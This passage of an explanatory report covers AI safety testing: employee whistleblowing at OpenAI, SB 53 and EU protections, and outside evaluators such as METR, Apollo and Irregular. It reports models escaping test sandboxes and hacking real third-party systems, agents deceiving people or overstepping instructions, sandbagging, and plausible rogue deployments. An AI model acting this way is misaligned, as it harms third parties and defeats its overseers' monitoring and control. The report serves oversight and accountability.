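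In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After Vox's report, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. In July whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

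Launch dates put pressure on testers too. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders hurried the safety tests of the model GPT-4o and went ahead with its May launch although employees objected to the timing, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, describes a similar case from 2026, in which two employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

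In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if the account of the warnings is right, OpenAI's staff spotted the weakness in time and could not get anyone to act on it.

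The employer can also influence what its researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He had left OpenAI by then and was giving his own impression. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

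### Routes past a manager

In-house testers who disagree with their managers can usually appeal to someone more senior. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are good enough. The leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions through its Safety and Security Committee. The group's chair serves for a year, which a spokesperson cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But after that short term, the chair again depends on the managers whose launches she has been judging.

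In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had worked on extreme risks, and divided the work among other groups, according to CTech. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development. The change may well do that, but it may also leave more testers reporting to managers responsible for shipping products.

In the summer of 2024, a group of senators noted in a letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz that OpenAI required its suppliers to run whistleblower channels and ban retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns, dated October 2024, promises not to retaliate and gives staff an anonymous hotline, which they can use to report breaches of the Preparedness Framework. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously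 report breaches to the officer responsible for the policy, and promises a way to reach the board if the report concerns that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

These routes all lead to someone else in the company or on its board. They can work when the problem is one stubborn manager, but are much weaker when the leadership wants the launch. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni had spoken to a board member and a senior executive about his proposal to keep models' reasoning visible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI accused him of a leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming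 document with three outside researchers. Neither man has proved that speaking to directors cost him his job, but colleagues considering the same step will have noticed that both were dismissed.

### What in-house testers do better

Still, a developer that handed its testing entirely to outsiders would probably be more dangerous. Korbak helped trace why Astra and similar models had become harder to monitor. Such work requires training records, unreleased versions of the model and conversations with the people who chose the training methods. In-house staff can also follow a model through months of training, whereas SecureBio had four working days with Astra.

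Employees who test their own company's models can also get problems fixed. Constantin reported that at the end of October OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The company ran this test itself and knew what it was looking for, so the result is weaker evidence than a live detection would be. Still, OpenAI's staff could install better monitors, which an outside evaluator could only have recommended.

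Outside evaluators also rely on these employees to argue their case in internal discussions that only employees can attend. METR needed someone inside OpenAI who understood the logs, and Korbak says he argued internally that METR's access was too narrow. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property.

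Employees also have some bargaining power, because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals would hire them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies listen to objections partly because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it, and Altman later endorsed the idea. But threatening to resign gives employees more influence than resigning does. Transformer counted eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, and each lost the access that had made them useful as testers.

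### When a secret is also a safety finding

OpenAI had good reasons to guard its model designs. Competitors would pay a great deal for them, and a leak could make AI more dangerous by setting off a race to copy a risky technique. The three researchers shared this worry, and wrote that the article in The Information had undermined their attempt to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs with other companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised a similar concern about a race.

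However, a model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read, so an evaluator may need to know something about that design to judge whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving agent. Balesni says he dealt with this by getting permission to speak to Greenblatt and removing company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. This works as long as he and his employer agree about what counts as a secret. Anthropic has tried to settle that beforehand by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture.

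In-house testers rarely have a legal duty to warn anyone outside the company, unlike auditors under Section 10A. California places the equivalent duty on AI developers, which must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but their employees may stay silent. An employee who does speak up may break a contract by warning the wrong person.

### What California's law protects

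California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI company employees specific protection if they do decide to speak. An employee who wants to rely on it has to get past several conditions:

1. The employer must be a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI and Anthropic are the sort of company the legislature had in mind.
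2. The employee must be a "covered employee", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have protection if they report a violation of the law, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.
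3. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency.
4. The employee must tell the right person. According to FindLaw, this means the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

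An employee who meets these conditions and suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

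Safety testers are the most obvious covered employees, but LawAI considers the category ambiguous. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* defines critical safety incidents to include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Someone who tests models for deception surely qualifies as a covered employee, but an engineer who maintains the computers that run the tests may not, even if she is the first to notice that an AI agent has escaped.

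The danger must also be catastrophic. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a cyberattack by unsupervised AI agents, but a tester who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face would still have needed grounds to expect harm on that scale. Breaches of a company's own safety framework are often easier to report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a tester who knows that her company skipped a test its framework requires can report the omission without predicting a disaster.

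Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). By January 2027 the attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries should give the public a first idea of whether anyone uses the law.

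### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider group of people than SB 53 does, including employees, former staff, job applicants, shareholders, and people who work for contractors, so an outside evaluator's staff may qualify. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has had an online tool for such reports since November 2025. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal the breach.

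The EU whistleblower directive protects only reports of legal breaches, so it does not cover dangers that the AI Act does not regulate. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, which makes it more useful to a tester in Paris than to one in San Francisco.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies, so the House Democrats could only ask Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. If neither bill is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

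Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Wiblin says Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. If it became law, employees in California would lose the easier of SB 53's two grounds for a report, a breach of those requirements.

### Telling an evaluator instead of a regulator

SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR or any other private evaluator. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's models, is a government body but not a federal authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is probably a federal authority. An employee could therefore send the same worrying transcript to three organisations that test the same model and be protected for only one of the messages.

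The EU directive also gives little protection to employees who report to an outside evaluator. A company may appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, and a report to an evaluator appointed in this way would count as an internal report. Otherwise the evaluator is neither an internal channel nor an authority. The directive protects public disclosures under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public, but a private message to an evaluator such as METR is not public. Grassley's bill, as introduced, covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company who can act on them. US federal trade secret law lets an employee disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, so a worried tester would be safer calling a lawyer than an evaluator.

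In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's legislature partly addressed their concern about unregulated dangers but did not include the independent organisation.

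There is a case for not protecting employees' disclosures to evaluators. A regulator has legal duties of confidentiality and answers to elected officials, whereas anyone can call themselves an evaluator. If the law protected disclosures to all evaluators, an employee could give a company's most valuable secrets to a rival's consultant and claim to be raising a safety concern. A legislature could deal with this by protecting disclosures only to state-certified evaluators, and California already has a law for certifying verification organisations.

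If Korbak sued under SB 53, his messages to METR would probably not help him, but his warnings to his own managers might, because they went to people with authority over him and he was plausibly a covered employee. He would need to show that he reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to explain its reasons and prove that it would have fired him anyway. Korbak and Balesni therefore have a stronger legal case if OpenAI fired them for the reason they suspect rather than the one they say it gave.

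Someone like Korbak, whose job is to talk to an evaluator, depends on the employer's permission. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Written rules would reduce honest mistakes and make pretexts harder to invent, but OpenAI would still write the rules and be the first to decide whether a message had broken them.

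## Outside evaluators who work by invitation

OpenAI could fire Korbak but not the people at METR he talked to, though it can still decide whether they see its next model. Most outside testing of unreleased models is by invitation. The developer chooses an evaluator, has it sign a non-disclosure agreement and gives it access to a version of the model for days or weeks. The evaluator runs its own tests and sends the results to the developer, which decides whether to release the model and with what protections. The public usually gets a summary in the system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model, and sometimes a longer report by the evaluator. The evaluator's access then ends, and it needs a new invitation to test the next model.

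### From early pilots to the Frontier Risk Report

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a team from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test the model for signs that it could seek power on its own. The team, which later became METR, had access to several early versions but could not train them further on particular tasks. It had no access to the released version, which had overcome some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would require both further training of this kind and testing of the released version.

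METR wrote in 2024 that its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should consider them audits, as some people had. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. The non-disclosure agreements gave METR neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it had found, so the public would have had to hear about anything alarming from the developer.

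METR published its next evaluation of a named model, GPT-4o, in August 2024, almost 17 months later. By September 2026 the list in METR's *Featured Research* had 15 such evaluations, 12 of them marked as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download. For every listed evaluation of a model that a company keeps on its own servers, METR had that company's cooperation.

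Invited evaluators now have more access than METR did in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), biology and hacking specialists tested GPT-5 with and without its protections, and several organisations could read its chain of thought. Reading it helps them catch sandbagging, when a model notices a test and deliberately does badly.

Sometimes OpenAI asks outsiders to criticise its methods rather than run their own tests. Before it released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks studying the procedure and the results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it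 had rejected the others.

Invited evaluators depend heavily on what the company tells them. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR admitted that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

For a broader evaluation in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how they used AI agents internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the resulting Frontier Risk Report, published in May, concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a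 large one from a company actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Other evidence could only come from the companies, such as descriptions of their monitoring and incidents they reported privately to METR. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, either to finish the task or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

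Each company received a private report. METR explained in posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* that the company could then approve which of its unpublished evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. Companies could therefore withhold evidence for METR's conclusions from readers, but could not change the conclusions. The main conclusions are about AI companies in general, so readers can't tell from them which of the four ran the greatest risk. Taking part was also voluntary, so a company that expected an unfavorable report could have declined.

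METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at its public launch. A model may have been in use inside the company before its launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

### What an evaluator signs

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which it calls suppliers. An evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication only if the use is not commercial, discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the output of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and anything the evaluator discovered by using that model.

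If an evaluator finds something so alarming that OpenAI shelves the model, the finding stays confidential, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to publish what may be its most important result. The danger to the public would be smaller because nobody outside OpenAI could use the model, but OpenAI's own staff might keep using it. Internal use was the subject of the Frontier Risk Report.

The terms of the contract are confidential too, so an evaluator would have needed permission to tell its readers what it had agreed to. In one of the excerpts, most of the secrecy ends after two years, but trade secrets remain confidential.

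OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Such a review has its uses, because a developer can spot mistakes about its own model. But the contract does not limit OpenAI's approval to those two grounds, at least in the published excerpts. An evaluator whose draft OpenAI rejected for some other reason would have to rely on the company's blog post. (The agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research and others a year later give evaluators more freedom.)

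OpenAI reviewed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. METR left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had sent OpenAI six days before publication. METR's Lucas Sato listed these redactions in an online comment and said that none of them had affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that claim, but they know what kind of material is missing, which they can't learn from most redacted documents.

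### Donations and free tokens

METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies mainly on donations from sources such as the Pew and Packard foundations and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. It also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, CNBC reported, METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 came to $13.6 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, but METR can afford to turn down a developer's money.

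METR has also become stricter about who may donate. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction.

METR still depends on free tokens from developers for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use of their models. METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and mentions the tokens separately. OpenAI, however, counts credits for using its models as compensation, so by its definition METR does receive some. METR could probably replace many of the tokens with its donors' money, since anyone can buy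 access to a released model, but it has no way to buy access to an unreleased one.

Developers also compete with METR for staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, especially because of soaring pay at AI companies. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. An employee who might later want a better-paid job at a developer has a personal reason not to annoy it, even if METR takes no money from that company. METR's new funds may help by letting it pay people enough to stay.

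### Fees, investors and products

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though it says some decline. It pays them directly, subsidises their use of its models, or both, and says that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI argues, correctly, that evaluators need stable funding, and few other clients will pay to test a model that only OpenAI has. However, an evaluator who earns the same fee whatever the result still wants to be hired again. In an interview with CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after a report that looked unfavourable.

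Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming and deception, takes the opposite view to METR about fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair pay and that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and any work that would misrepresent its research. It also turns down separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

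In January 2026 Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet, and that it had raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. One of Apollo's three board seats belongs to a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left that company. He is unlikely to favor the developers, but the other two board members can outvote him.

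Apollo also has a commercial product, Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code. Apollo announced it in February 2026 (Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers*). Meanwhile, Apollo tests the monitoring systems that developers build for themselves. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* mentions a pilot with Anthropic and another with OpenAI in September 2026, after which Apollo helped OpenAI deal with the weaknesses it had found.

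The product could bias Apollo in either direction. Apollo sells a monitoring tool, so it gains if customers hear that other monitoring tools are weak. But it has said that it will first offer the product to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Some of these may be the developers it evaluates, which could make Apollo reluctant to embarrass them. Apollo's published rule against outside money covers grants and investments but does not mention product sales. Apollo has published only some details of its policy, so the unpublished parts may cover sales. It keeps its product team separate from its researchers, which should help, though the same investors own both.

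Vals AI, a more ordinary start-up, builds benchmarks of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round that August, CNBC reported. Developers want high scores on such benchmarks but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. To please them, a benchmark company would have to overstate a model's abilities, and a safety tester would have to understate them. In both cases the investors expect the company to grow, which is easier if developers like working with it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". His warning supports the system of government-licensed evaluators that Fathom promotes.

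Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well models can hack, sells its services to the models' developers. It raised $80 million in 2025 in a round led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and has said it earns millions of dollars a year, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. If its revenue is still on that scale, losing one of the few developers of leading models as a customer could hurt it badly. METR's donors could make up for such a loss, but investors who want a return are less likely to.

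### The client behind FrontierMath

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a test of exceptionally hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which hardly anyone outside the two organisations had known about.

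In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained in an online forum that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, conceded that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also disclosed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had only verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

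OpenAI's access to the answers mattered more than its funding, because a company that holds the answers can inflate its score without training on them directly, for instance by choosing the version of a model that scores best. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the o3 result, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had used more computing power for its December figure, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. The gap between the scores therefore does not prove that anyone cheated, but it does show that readers could have concluded little from OpenAI's announcement alone.

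Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work. It also withheld the solutions to some problems from OpenAI, so that it could compare a model's performance on those problems with its performance on problems whose solutions the company had. Epoch still takes money from companies whose models it measures, but Epoch AI's *Support us* now publicly lists commissioned work, including model evaluations for xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic and a benchmark for METR.

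### When a test harms somebody else

The evaluators' contracts cover confidentiality, publication and pay between two parties. In the summer of 2026, models under test got into the computers of organisations that were not party to any of these contracts.

Anthropic disclosed the first of these cases on 30 July. Three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a similar test. The next day the news site The Information reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's online service, and Meta confirmed it. In all three cases the models were supposed to attack simulated targets but could reach the internet. In a separate incident in July,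 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face.

Irregular was involved in all three cases, but it is less clear who was in charge of each test. Griffin and Metz write that Anthropic was testing its models in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of what the company called a "misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". Meta called the cause of its incident "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". Irregular said that the Meta incident involved the same test environment problem as Anthropic's. If so, Meta blamed Irregular alone for a problem that Anthropic blamed on both Irregular and itself.

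Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Meta learned of its own from Irregular, which told its client, as a contractor should. Irregular has been much less forthcoming with the public. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company whether the flaw had affected any other clients. A spokesperson said that its investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular may be evading the question, or it may be meeting its obligations to clients, because a contract like OpenAI's would forbid it to reveal what had happened to another developer's model. A tester that answers mainly to its clients cannot easily warn the public about them, even when its own mistake caused the harm.

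Redress is even harder to trace. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts, and Irregular promised a white paper on how to contain models during such tests. The account and the paper may prevent further break-ins, but they don't help the organisations whose systems the models had already entered. Neither Meta nor OpenAI named the affected organisation when it disclosed the break-in, so outsiders could not ask that organisation whether anyone had offered compensation. Martin wrote on 7 August that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered.

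In principle these organisations have a better claim than Ultramares did, because a badly run test reached into their own systems, whereas Ultramares had relied on somebody else's report. The developer and the tester could also both have foreseen that a model trained to hack might do damage if it got out. It would be hard to prove which of the two had been careless, since each can blame the other and the records belong to them. A victim's losses might also consist mainly of staff time and the cost of an investigation, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm caused by negligence. How the developer and the tester split any damages depends on their contract, which outsiders usually can't read.

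So far officials have concentrated on the breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for which no outside tester shares the blame. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the breach, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. California later sued OpenAI over it.

The break-ins prompted at least one other evaluator to check its own work. At the end of August METR (2026) said an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It also disclosed that outsiders had attacked METR twice that year, in one case stealing a key that gave access to public models. METR said it believed the attackers had not obtained any sensitive information. Developers give evaluators like METR unreleased models and internal records, so a successful attack on an evaluator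 could expose secrets from several companies at once.

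## METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The first step in his plan was to let outside evaluators work inside the leading developers with roughly the access of an employee, and he named METR as a suitable evaluator.

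That left open who would decide what the evaluators could publish. On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over it, though both companies disputed parts of the account. Two days later Anthropic announced terms that give METR considerable freedom. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in them, according to a second Reuters story carried by NDTV. Publicity may have helped bring about the terms, or the talks may already have been heading that way.

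### What METR may see and publish

Six METR employees now have desks in Anthropic's offices, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

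Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the same evaluators may work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception matters because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read, as the dispute over OpenAI's Astra showed. But evaluators can only ask for an exception if they already suspect that the design hides something important.

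Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Under OpenAI's published contract of November 2025, by contrast, evaluators needed written approval before publishing.

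The value of METR's right to complain depends on its willingness to use it. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced how it ran the exercise. It had let companies drop out silently and had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without an explicit note in the text. METR was unusually frank about this, but readers of its next report still can't take the absence of a complaint as proof that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

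On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR set out what it wants from developers in general: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly provide the openness, and METR has said its report will describe the scope and limitations of its work. It is less clear whether the terms provide for private interviews. Encouraging employees to share information doesn't guarantee that their managers won't learn what they said, and after the dismissals at OpenAI some employees will want that guarantee.

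The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets from an organisation that also works with its competitors, but it makes the team's analysis harder to check, because the colleagues best able to spot a mistake would need Anthropic's permission to look at the evidence.

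### SecureBio, Accenture and the three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question with the access Anthropic chooses to give, and they need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it so far.

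SecureBio, which had four days to test OpenAI's Astra, is in Anthropic's first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the report that Anthropic published in August. Afterwards Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic says it starts new evaluators at a low tier to find out whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. That is a sensible precaution with information about biological weapons, but it means that SecureBio is writing a review that Anthropic must approve while hoping that Anthropic will promote it.

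Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, a month before METR. Specialists from Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought this year, are to attack Anthropic's models in search of weaknesses, test the safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising embedded specialists access "comparable to an employee's", with the details "still being worked out". By mid-October, however, only METR had such access. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

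Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of the work, but Accenture is large enough to lose this fee without much trouble, so it may well pass the test of financial dependence. But that test does not cover the two firms' joint business group. When they announced the group in December 2025, they said about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model.

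US accounting rules would not allow an auditor to enter such a venture. The SEC bars a listed company's auditor from having a direct business relationship with the company, except as its auditor or as an ordinary customer.

According to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture may also evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic. But it would need their business to earn back an investment that large, so it would have a reason to become known as an evaluator that developers like. Anthropic thinks that government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. That would remove the conflict of interest created by the fee, but not the one created by the joint business group.

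Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, committed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If the ban on equity applies to an evaluator's parent company, Hugging Face may violate it.

### How fast Anthropic's research is going

On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Press reports give different start dates for METR's access because it had two arrangements with the company. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to METR's own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work began well before METR's evaluators were embedded and is separate from that arrangement. So METR had extensive access to one kind of data from 12 August, and its embedded team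 had started work by 15 October.

The difference in dates matters because the terms also differed. In the investigation that began in August, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up the development of AI. If models help build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can't measure this well because they only see the models a company decides to release.

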